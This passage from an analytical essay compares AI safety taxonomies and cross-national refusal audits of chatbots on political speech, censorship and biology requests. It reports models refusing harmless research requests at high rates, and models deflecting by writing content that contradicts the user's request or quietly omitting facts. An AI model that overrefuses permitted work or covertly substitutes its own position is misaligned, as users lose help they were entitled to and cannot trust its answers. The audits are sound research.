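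To test the filter, the team collected 1,448 answers to culturally sensitive questions, most of them from five chatbots. Three raters, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, judged each answer. About 20% of the answers from two Arabic models, Fanar and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, scored below 3, compared with 30% to 37% for general-purpose models, which included Alibaba's Qwen and models from OpenAI and Google. The Chinese model did not stand apart from the American ones, as it should have if American norms were the main problem. A shared shortage of Arab cultural training would explain the result better, though Qwen may also have learned from American material.

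The two scores overlap because the instructions for judging harmlessness also mention "Arab culture and Islamic values", which brings local norms into the general safety score. But much of FanarGuard's definition of harm came from abroad. Its designers used public English-language safety datasets, translated them with Google Translate, and had four foreign models score the answers: two from Alibaba, one from Google and one from the Canadian company Cohere.

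According to *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter version of FanarGuard is now the moderation filter in Qatar's Arabic system. A Gulf developer has therefore combined a largely imported safety standard with its own cultural standard.

### What companies and governments both restrict

National law could still explain the categories that the lists share. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) can help check this because it builds a taxonomy from actual rules. Researchers, mostly at American universities, read 16 policies from nine developers in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and China. They also read five government documents from China, two from the EU and one from the United States. They read line by line, without using language models, and recorded every risk. They grouped the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

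Only seven of the 45 categories appeared in at least 12 of the 13 sets of company policies: privacy, sensitive data, harassment, other crimes, the celebration of suffering, commercial sexual content and child sexual abuse.

Governments' lists also overlapped, but on other subjects. The EU and Chinese documents each covered 23 of the 45 categories. The study gives two figures for the US document, 16 and 20. It also gives the number of categories common to all three governments as seven but lists ten, including privacy, discrimination, automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as medicine.

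The ten do not include hate speech, sexual content or self-harm, which MLCommons, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba all restrict, so the overlap between these governments' rules cannot explain why the classifiers agree on those subjects. The study left out ordinary criminal law, which might explain some of the agreement. But a company would not want its chatbot to encourage suicide even if no law prohibited it, and the study found that companies together listed more risks than governments did.

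National law had a clearer effect on the unusual rules. DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese developers, covered more than 90% of the categories in China's main rules for generative AI and were the only companies with rules against disrupting social order. The American document, a 2023 executive order, included warnings that AI could worsen jobs and increase the surveillance of workers. None of the company policies, including those of the four American developers, addressed these risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

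A shared category can hide national differences. Under "celebrating suffering", the study grouped Mistral's ban on denying events such as the Holocaust, Cohere's ban on belittling victims, and DeepSeek and Baidu's ban on "whitewashing" wars of aggression. The Chinese wording may reflect the memory of Japan's invasion. All four developers count as covering the category, though a user could easily break one of these bans without breaking the others.

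*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turned the taxonomy into a safety test for models. Because some of its 314 risks come from Chinese regulations, a high refusal rate partly measures compliance with those regulations. An American model that scores badly in the category on subverting state power may be following its developer's policy.

### How American is the standard?

The best evidence for the American-default claim comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who designed AILuminate, an international standard. They describe its physical and nonphysical hazards as a minimum "for all models in all regions". Yet they list as a limitation that a global, multilingual team wrote the prompts and guidelines in American English and "in alignment with US cultural norms". They add that there was no public comment period.

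The shared hazard lists and classifiers don't specify which norms they apply, and their definitions rarely follow American law. The hate category covers much more speech than American law prohibits. The defamation rule expressly allows damaging falsehoods about people who have been dead for at least 25 years, whereas American law generally doesn't let anyone sue for defaming the dead, however recent the death. Llama Guard gives "producing unlicensed firearms" as an example of a crime, although US federal law generally allows people to make a gun for their own use without a licence. Its list of protected characteristics includes caste, which federal civil rights statutes do not name.

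Elections are an exception. Both AILuminate and Llama Guard refer to the "time, place, or manner" of voting, which echoes the US Constitution's clause on the "Times, Places and Manner" of holding congressional elections. But the lists from Mistral, Alibaba and Qatar have no category for voting information, so they have not adopted this American legal wording.

Corporate practice fits the evidence better than law does, but American companies differ on what they count as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's results show this incidentally. Its largest version matched OpenAI's labels better in loose mode, scoring 81 out of 100, than in strict mode, where it scored 69. On NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, it scored higher in strict mode, with 91 compared with 76 in loose mode.

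MLCommons is also more international than its admission suggests. The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore helped develop AILuminate, and the contributors include people from Makerere University in Uganda, an Abu Dhabi university, an Indian civic technology group and the European Commission's AI Office. American institutions still have a strong position. One of the three chairs works at Google, one at Stanford and one at a Dutch university. Employees of Meta, Google and NVIDIA took part, while no contributor is listed as working for Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. No contributor is listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic either, so the standard is not the work of the whole American industry.

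Versions in other languages have so far done little to change the rules. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that MLCommons released a French version at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. MLCommons has used it to grade a Mistral model on the same 12 hazards. The project's stated approach is to enforce the same safety policies in every language. The French test therefore checks whether a model follows the common standard in French, which is little evidence of whether it follows French law.

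MLCommons went further for Hindi. The main suppliers of prompts had relied on machine translation and a layperson's knowledge of India, so MLCommons hired Tattle, an Indian civic technology group, to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with journalists, social workers and psychologists. Such prompts can reveal insults that a translated test would miss, but they don't change the definition of hate.

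Developers don't have to accept any of these definitions. Meta lets users rewrite Llama Guard's categories, and Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* shows how customers can set a separate threshold for each category. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, labels content under whatever policy a developer gives it, as *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explains. A developer in Doha could give it a rule against insulting religion, and a developer in Paris could give it a rule against denying genocide. However, the model's interpretation of "insult" or "denial" would still come from OpenAI's training.

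## Audits that put the same questions to models from several countries

Researchers can use a prompt audit to find out what usage policies and hazard lists don't show, such as how a chatbot responds when someone asks for a post defending Jair Bolsonaro or a text about Tiananmen. They give several models the same set of requests and count how many each one declines.

Most researchers query the models through an API, an interface for programs rather than people. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit of four American and three Chinese models, points out that companies may add hidden instructions or filters to the API too, so the results describe the deployed service rather than the model alone.

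### What counts as a refusal

Suppose a user asks for a Facebook post arguing that Taiwan is a sovereign state. The service might return an error, apologise and decline, offer a neutral summary, or write a post arguing the opposite. Most researchers would count the first two as refusals, but they disagree about the others, which can considerably change the number of refusals reported.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard censorship, which is open refusal, from soft censorship. Hard censorship takes three forms. In an error refusal, the service returns an error message instead of an answer. A canned refusal is a preset message, which the researchers recognise because the same words appear in response to many different questions. They call all other refusals generated, meaning the model composed the wording. Errors and canned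 messages suggest a service filter, while generated refusals more likely come from post-training.

Soft censorship means leaving something important out of an answer without saying so, such as omitting the accusations of genocide from a biography of Stalin. Noels and colleagues use the word "censorship" without claiming that anyone intended the omission.

A model can also deflect, which means withholding the requested help without openly refusing. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, and it instead produced a passage calling the island an "inalienable part of China". They identified refusals from a list of phrases such as "I can't comply with", so an answer like this did not count as a refusal. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State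 Alignment* (2026) rejects phrase lists for this reason and instead uses two AI judges, each of which labelled all 21,708 answers.

AI judges don't always agree either. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, compared three judges on answers from two models. Their preferred judge, GPT-4o, matched the majority label for 97% of one model's answers but only 86% of the other's. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore come from the judge.

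Some researchers discard refusals before they analyse the answers, which can hide the difference they are looking for. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias between nationalities, Llama 3.1 often refused prompts about North Koreans, while two other models did not. The usual procedure removed 154 refusals before any of the seven bias measures were calculated. *Cross-National Audit*, which compares answers in English with answers in a country's own language, also leaves refusals out of its updated results. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the prompts and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the comparison leaves out far more of what users would experience with DeepSeek than with GPT-5.5.

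### Lawful but controversial requests

Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent 64 English prompts to each of eight models. They chose subjects of active public debate and excluded anything illegal. The topics included reparations for racism in the United States, transgender athletes, Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election, and the origin of COVID-19. In 24 prompts the researchers asked for the arguments people make for a position, and in the other 40 for a Facebook post promoting one.

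They then classified each response as accepted or refused. A response that contradicted the request counted as refused, but one that did what the user asked and added counterarguments counted as accepted.

| Model | Developer's country | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All accepted | Same company, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
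| Llama 4 | United States | 100% | 93% | 95% | |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | France | 100% | 93% | 95% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 79% | 80% | 80% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 75% | 40% | 53% | |

Acceptance rates among the five American models ranged from 73% to 100%, a spread of 27 points. The American average was about 21 points higher than the Chinese average, so the choice of American company mattered at least as much as the choice between the two countries.

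GPT-5 and DeepSeek have the same score, which works out to 51 of 64 prompts each. GPT-5 refused 13 requests for Facebook posts and none for arguments, while DeepSeek refused eight for posts and five for arguments. Every argument that DeepSeek or Qwen refused to make concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs, Taiwan or Xi Jinping's consolidation of power. The other six models would set out the arguments for any position on the list.

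The American models' refusals are harder to trace to law, since the First Amendment protects a Facebook post blaming Europe for global poverty. Company caution about advocacy is a better explanation, because Claude would list the arguments for a view even when it declined to write a post promoting it. But Mistral, which is based in Paris, agreed to write 93% of the posts, compared with 58% for Claude, so this caution had not become the norm there, or at Meta or xAI.

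American companies had also become less restrictive. In February 2024, Anthropic's model accepted none of the Facebook posts, Google's accepted 33% and OpenAI's 56%. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a blog post about the 2024 exercise, quotes its finding that most chatbots refused over 40% of the prompts and would often support only one side of an argument. The 2025 set had more prompts, so the two years are not strictly comparable, but Anthropic's rise from 0% to 58% is too large to dismiss easily.

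The smaller differences are less reliable. Each prompt accounts for 1.6 percentage points, so Claude trailed GPT-5 by only four prompts, and the researchers submitted each prompt to each model only once. They chose the topics by consensus rather than by sampling a source such as news headlines, and a team in Delhi might have picked quite different controversies. They did check 12 prompts by hand in each company's chatbot and found refusal rates consistent with the API.

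A count of refusals can also miss answers that reverse the user's position. The Future of Free Speech reports that its partners at Princeton University asked models for social media posts opposing a view, and some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues would have counted those posts as refusals, but checking answers against a list of refusal phrases would have classed them as help.

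SpeechMap, a volunteer-run project that tests new models on requests for contentious speech, has similar results. Mistral Large 3 scored 98.1%, just above Grok 4 at 98%. When SpeechMap began ranking companies by their recent models, xAI came first out of 19, Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th. Mistral later moved into first place. If Mistral is following an American company, it is more likely to be xAI than OpenAI or Anthropic.

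xAI's Grok 4 Fast first scored about 78% on SpeechMap. After the results appeared, xAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce refusals and asked for a retest, in which one version scored 94% and the other 98%. Much of the original gap between Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 therefore came from a few hidden instructions, although someone comparing the two scores might have attributed it to different training.

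### Political figures and the home audience

Noels and colleagues at Ghent University studied a much larger set of 156,486 answers from 14 models: seven American, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli. They used the prompt "Tell me about" for each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Another AI model compared each answer with a Wikipedia summary and decided whether it broadly matched, described someone else or was a refusal. Refusals made up 3.3% of the answers.

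They conclude that suppression is mostly tailored to a provider's domestic audience. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, fit this pattern best, since they refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most about people from the United States and other developed countries.

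But many of the other models had no clear home pattern, and only the Russian models refused most often in their main home language. The conclusion is therefore well supported for Russia, partly supported for China, and only weakly supported as a general rule.

Gemini is the most interesting case for the claim that content policies default to American norms. American law doesn't stop a chatbot from describing American politicians, so Google's caution about them was probably a company decision. If the same filter runs worldwide, a student in Nairobi who asks about a US senator may be blocked by a rule designed with American politics in mind. Noels and colleagues also tested Gemini with most filters off and got far fewer refusals, but they used a different version of the model, so the filters may not account for the whole difference.

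The models also refused in different ways. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. GigaChat and YandexGPT used canned messages, as did Baidu's Wenxiaoyan on rare occasions. All the models generated refusals themselves, and YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral did so most often.

Some of these generated refusals probably reflected a lack of knowledge. Noels and colleagues read through examples and found models saying that they did not know the person. When a prompt misspelled the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, Mistral replied that it relied on its training data, which counted as a refusal. Gemini's reply that there were two famous people called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, also counted as one. Mistral had the second-highest refusal rate among the Western models and refused most in Arabic, which may reflect gaps in its knowledge more than unwillingness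 to discuss the people named.

To measure soft censorship, Noels and colleagues looked for accusations and praise connected with international crimes, human rights and the UN's development goals. If at least 80% of the models made the same point about a politician, such as crediting them with advancing human rights or accusing them of a war crime, the researchers counted its omission by any other model as soft censorship. GPT-4o, for example, omitted at least one such accusation for 9% of the 310 accused figures from developed countries outside the study's other regional groups.

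The distinction between hard and soft censorship matters for Wenxiaoyan, which rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted things that other models mentioned. A count of refusals alone would make it look open. Claude and YandexGPT also had high omission rates. All three gave shorter answers than average, which may partly explain the omissions.

The 80% rule is the bigger problem for comparing countries, because half the models were American. A Chinese model that left out a human rights accusation departed from a mostly Western consensus, whether or not the accusation was true or important. Noels and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models. The models reached a consensus on only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, too few to support much of a conclusion.

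### Requests based on censored material

Yadav and colleagues built their requests from tweets and from prompts on subjects sensitive in China. The tweets came from Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, and had broken the platform's rules or drawn a government takedown request. The researchers used a DeepSeek model to turn the tweets into blunt requests and to adapt the Chinese prompts to the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel. For example, a request to undermine the "One China" principle on Taiwan's behalf became a request to challenge the EU's authority on France's behalf. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused the Taiwan version but helped with the French one.

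The seven models completely refused between 19% and 63% of the 3,600 prompts in the final set. Both extremes came from American models, OLMo (a small model from a Seattle research institute) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen refused 39%, GPT-4o 37%, and Mistral's Mixtral 20%.

The ranking changes when the count includes partial refusals, in which the model objects but then gives some help. A version of DeepSeek R1 completely refused 26% of requests, far fewer than GPT-4o, but both models reach 48% when partial refusals are included. This version is also an imperfect example of a Chinese model, because its developer made it by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek's outputs.

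To separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals, Yadav and colleagues softened each request to ask only whether the model could answer questions about the topic. They reasoned that this question is harmless, so a refusal must be a reaction to the subject. DeepSeek refused 12% of these questions and Llama 3.1 8B refused 27%, and the researchers concluded that both models actively apply censorship.

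The evidence against Llama is weak. About 87% of its replies to the milder questions were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the 27% refusal rate excludes them. Refusals made up only about 3% of all its replies. The test also makes it easy for a model to look open. Qwen refused 39% of the original requests but only 5% of the milder ones, and a model that agrees to answer questions about Taiwan may still decline the next question it gets.

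The comparison between settings is more useful. The models complied most with requests about the United States and France and least with those about China and Russia. The Oversight Board later found a similar gap in requests for political criticism. Models refused 34% of these requests for restrictive countries and 14% for permissive ones. On Yadav and colleagues' compliance scale, Qwen scored 0.71 for the American setting and 0.53 for the Chinese one. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by almost the same amount, from 0.55 to 0.38. Chinese law may explain the drop for Qwen, a Chinese model, but not for Llama, which Meta developed. Llama's drop could come from text about China in its training data or from a general tendency to comply less in authoritarian settings.

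Yadav and colleagues nevertheless conclude that refusals do not differ by country, because models that complied often in one setting usually did so in the others. The models do rank in a similar order across settings, but the conclusion understates the drop for China.

### How quickly refusals change

Most audits test models at a single point in time, but Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test about every two weeks. They reported results from July to September 2025. They gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages and asked the models to repeat it. They also ran the text through OpenAI's moderation service, a safety classifier. The pages covered 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. DeepSeek received everything in both English and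 Chinese.

The overall refusal rates were similar, at 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5, and 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese for DeepSeek. On the Chinese topics, DeepSeek refused about 31% of questions in both languages, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. The overall rates alone would make DeepSeek look more open than GPT-4.1.

GPT-5's lower refusal rate appears consistent with the fall in refusals at American companies, but much of the difference comes from refusals in which GPT-4.1 said the text was too long. These made up about 70% of its refusals, although it had repeated hundreds of longer pages. Without refusals that cited length, both models' rates would be a little over 1%. GPT-5 also offered summaries and versions with passages removed, which Dai and colleagues did not count as refusals, so some of the apparent decline may come from GPT-5 offering these instead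 of refusing.

Refusal rates on individual topics changed abruptly. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20% of them, and GPT-4.1 reached 30% soon afterwards. OpenAI had announced no change. Texas was passing a law that week to let people sue distributors of abortion pills, and Dai and colleagues raise the possibility of a connection. A connection would mean that a Texas law affected what a user in Paris could get from ChatGPT, but the only evidence for one is the timing.

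These percentages also rest on few pages. The increase on GPT-5 came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". To check that the change at GPT-4.1 was not due to chance, Dai and colleagues ran some prompts another 100 times. The model refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times, and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated the last of these pages in the regular test. A single attempt per prompt, as in the audit of eight models, can easily miss a model's usual response.

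Over the whole period, DeepSeek changed its response to only seven pages in English and three in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. Many of DeepSeek's refusals were error messages reading "Content Exists Risk". A filter with fairly fixed rules would explain both the small number of changes and the errors.

### Company, topic and language

Audits from 2026 extend the comparison beyond political speech. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 biology requests to 19 models in May, five times each. The requests came in matched sets of three. For example, a set could ask for help designing a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin. Three AI judges sorted the answers into five classes, from full help to an irrelevant or empty reply, and counted deflections as indirect refusals.

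For the harmless human proteins, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot refused 91.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Amazon's Nova Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 never refused. The median refusal rate was 4.3% for the American models and 1.5% for the Asian ones. A statistical test found no effect of country, but with so few models it could have missed a moderate one. Mistral was the only European company included.

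Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused far more often than the rest, even after allowing for task type and risk level. Nearly all of those refusals cited a safety policy, which suggests a common filter. The newer model was again no more open than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which had refused only 33% of the harmless requests, so the trend towards fewer refusals on political subjects did not carry over to biology. The researchers all work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and treat refusals mainly as an obstacle to research.

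They also included 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 each refused once in 75 attempts. Light safety training, as well as a commitment to open debate, may therefore help explain Mistral's high acceptance rates elsewhere.

Models from the same company can differ greatly in how often they refuse requests, so one model does not reliably represent its company, let alone its country. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models with prompts about international conflicts. The larger of OpenAI's two downloadable models refused 21.1% of requests and the smaller one refused 0.7%. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 refused 22.2% and 10.6%, while Mistral's model refused none.

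National differences show most clearly in which topics models refuse to discuss. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports. Eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts (0.08%), and no other model refused. The main trigger was the name of a Chinese political leader in the report. Mentions of the Hong Kong protests also triggered refusals, even when the company was not Chinese. These refusals are among the clearest signs of national influence in any of the audits, although an overall rate this low would normally count as no difference.

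Refusals can also vary with the language of the prompt, which an English-only audit cannot detect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small models on criminal-law material in French and German. Apertus, a Swiss model, refused 8 French requests and 10 German ones. When the researchers added an opening that placed the request in a supreme court, it refused 125 in French and only 19 in German. Llama refused heavily in both languages and Qwen hardly at all. With that opening, Apertus would have seemed about as permissive as Qwen in a German-only audit but closer to Llama in a French-only one.

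## Experiments that keep the request and change the country

A model may refuse many political requests because its developer restricts politics or because it refuses many requests on any topic, and researchers often can't tell which from a prompt audit. Kimi K2.6 refused over 90% of harmless biology requests in May 2026, so a high refusal rate on politics would prove little about Chinese censorship. Comparing it with an American model would not settle the question, because the two models differ in many ways besides their country of origin.

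Researchers can avoid most of this problem by sending one model the same request twice and changing only the country. General caution should affect both versions equally, so if the model keeps refusing only one, the country must be affecting its answers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Kimi offered a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers replaced the city names with Chinese ones, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels.

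When Yadav and colleagues changed the country in a request, the wording changed too. Liu and colleagues changed only the city names and the word for the government.

Changing only the country in a request also changes the situation it describes. Organising a sit-in is far more dangerous in Chongqing than in Boston, even if the prompt calls both lawful. A difference in refusals therefore shows that the model treats the two places differently, but not whether the reason is deference to a government, concern for the user or caution about the law.

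### The same strike in Guangzhou, Lyon and Riverton

Liu and colleagues wrote requests from "an ordinary citizen" on 18 policy topics, including the minimum wage and rules for online speech. In one, the citizen wanted help organising a peaceful, lawful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan against the Chinese government's minimum-wage policy. A second version set the strike in Lyon and Marseille, and a third set it in the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. They used the invented towns to check whether models react to place names in general.

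The citizen either supported or opposed the policy, and wanted either to organise other people or to research and write something alone. There were 216 requests across three kinds of place. The researchers sent them in English to four American models, four Chinese models and two small open-weight models, one from each country.

The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about invented places. The American models refused 22.9%, 0.0% and 0.3% respectively. Two AI reviewers labelled the answers and agreed on 96.6% of them. People who labelled a sample of 480 answers found a similar gap between requests about China and those about foreign democracies.

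| Model | Refused, about China | Refused, about a foreign democracy | Extra refusals when the user wants to organise others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 42 points |
| Four American models together | 22.9% | 0.0% | 14.5 points |

Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, comes closest to being cautious about every country, since it also refused most requests about Lyon or Toronto. The other three Chinese models refused only about one in eight foreign requests, and their refusals depended much more on whether the request concerned China.

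"Foreign" here means foreign to China, so the group includes the American models' own country. Four of the 18 topics used American cities, and the other 14 used cities in 12 other democracies. The American models helped with every request about the United States, including organised opposition to the government's redistricting plan. They showed no special caution about their own government, unlike all four Chinese models.

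Some topics don't suit China. A model might object to a petition about "voter-ID requirements" in Harbin because the premise is odd. But the gap was fairly steady across the 18 topics, including the minimum wage and pension reform, where the premise doesn't seem odd.

### Organising and criticising

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether models make the same distinction. Models that do would refuse to help organise a rally, even a pro-government one, more often than they would refuse to help with an essay criticising the government.

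On average, the Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising others than on whether it opposed the government. They refused 59.7% of requests to organise others and 32.6% of requests for solitary work, a difference of 27.1 points. They refused requests opposing the government 15.0 points more often than requests supporting it. They even refused requests for organised support of the government (53.7%) more often than requests for solitary criticism of it (41.7%).

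DeepSeek differed from the average, refusing solitary writing slightly more often than organising. Its refusals seem to have depended on China being the subject, while those of Doubao and Qwen also depended on the prospect of collective action. The censors' distinction therefore describes some Chinese models well and others poorly.

The Chinese models also didn't tolerate criticism the way the censors reportedly had. To test whether the models could tell criticism from mobilisation, the researchers asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled solitary criticism as involving no mobilisation 95.2% of the time, so their refusals don't come from confusion. Doubao often refused even to classify requests about organising political activity in China, declining 61 of 72 times.

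It is less certain that organised politics, rather than organising in general, triggers the refusals. In the comparison requests, which included a charity book drive and a blood-donation drive, organising raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by only 8 points. But there were just 12 such requests, and the 8 points amount to two refusals in 24. The contrast with politics is not statistically clear once the analysis accounts for having only four Chinese models.

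American models showed a similar pattern at a lower level. They refused 15.0% of requests to organise others and 0.5% of requests for solitary work. Nearly all of these refusals concerned China, which implies that American models refused about 45% of the requests to organise something there. They almost never refused to help one person write against the Chinese government. Asking to organise others rather than work alone raised their refusal rate by about 22 percentage points when the activity opposed the government and by 7 when it supported it.

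### The same requests in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models, the effect of organising barely changed, at 29.2 points, but the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to 18.4.

Part of the reason is that about 23% of the political answers in Chinese gave some help but hedged it heavily or steered the user towards official channels, compared with 2% in English. The main count did not treat these partial answers as refusals, though it did include answers that only sent the user to official channels. Counting the partial answers as unhelpful widens the Chinese-language gap to 32.3 points.

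That is still only about half the English gap, so deflection cannot be the whole explanation. In Chinese, the models may have refused fewer requests about China, more about other countries, or both. An auditor working only in Chinese and counting only refusals would have found less than a third of the English gap.

### A weaker comparison between nationalities

The same researchers also compared American and Chinese models directly, which is the more common method. They took 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging an election or censoring the press, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. American models refused 64.7% of the political requests and 94.3% of the others, while Chinese models refused 88.8% and 100%. The difference between the two countries' models was therefore 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for non-political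 ones.

With eight models, a gap of this size could easily be chance. Of the 70 ways to split them into two groups of four, 17 produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). The result also depends on two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without them the estimate is −0.9 points, so a study whose only American models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 would have found almost no national difference. The country swap produced much clearer evidence from the same eight models because it compared each one with itself.

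### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Oversight Board used the same method to examine whether models refuse more when a country's law punishes criticism of its rulers. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and published the results that July.

The Board chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce such laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Its targets in each were a leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. It put seven requests about each target to each model five times, which produced 13,524 usable responses.

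Two of the requests asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The Board counted a flyer that praised its target as a refusal, so the refusal rate also includes some deflection. The gap already mentioned comes from these two requests, which models refused 14% of the time for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones.

The other requests showed no such gap. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and models declined 41% of the time for both groups. Two asked for a justification of violence or a violent limerick, and models refused over 90% of the time for both. A general reluctance to discuss repressive countries would probably have affected the opinion questions too, so the gap seems specific to producing criticism.

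The Board gives both rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Developer's country | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
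| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's two models had smaller gaps than Claude, Llama or Gemini 3 Pro, so a reader could not identify the Chinese developer from these rates alone. Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, although the same written policy presumably covers both.

On the opinion questions, DeepSeek's V3.2 model gave an answer favourable to the Chinese authorities all 60 times that it answered, and R1 did so 84% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% for Grok 4 Fast. R1's answers were favourable to the Turkish authorities only 2% of the time. Both DeepSeek models always advised against protesting against the Chinese authorities. Their bias towards those authorities therefore showed more in the content of their answers than in how often they refused.

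These results may understate how often DeepSeek's own chatbot refuses requests. The Board ran the models on Google's cloud with the optional safety filters switched off, so the results don't include the effect of DeepSeek's own service filter. The average for the five restrictive countries could also hide a much higher refusal rate for China alone.

### Other countries' limits in American models

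In both experiments, American models refused more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a democracy, and the Board found a similar pattern for other restrictive states. The American-default claim, in its simple form, does not predict this. American law protects a flyer against the Thai king as fully as one against Donald Trump, and a company rule against attacking politicians would block both. Americans are hardly more protective of Xi Jinping than of their own presidents, so American public values don't explain the pattern either.

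Some American models instead partly reproduce limits that other states place on speech. The requests came from an Australian internet address, and the Board warns that someone in Brisbane who wants to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia may get less help than Australian law would allow.

The American companies applied different standards, however. The Board asked each model five times for a protest flyer against each leader. Llama refused every time for Xi and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, but only once for the Saudi crown prince. Gemini 3 Pro refused four times for the crown prince and three times for Xi. Both wrote all five flyers against Turkey's President Erdoğan, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only one.

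xAI is another awkward case for anyone who wants to generalise. Grok 4 Fast refused no flyers or limericks about any government, yet it declined 89% of the violent requests about restrictive jurisdictions and only 61% of those about permissive ones.

### Training text, safety and legal caution

Training text could carry a government's influence into a foreign company's model. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for Chinese state-coordinated media (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, May 2026). They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents (3.1 million), and in up to 24% of those that mention political leaders or institutions. They then trained a Llama 2 model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly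 80% of the time.

The influence need not be deliberate. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the researchers found no evidence of governments trying to steer chatbots.

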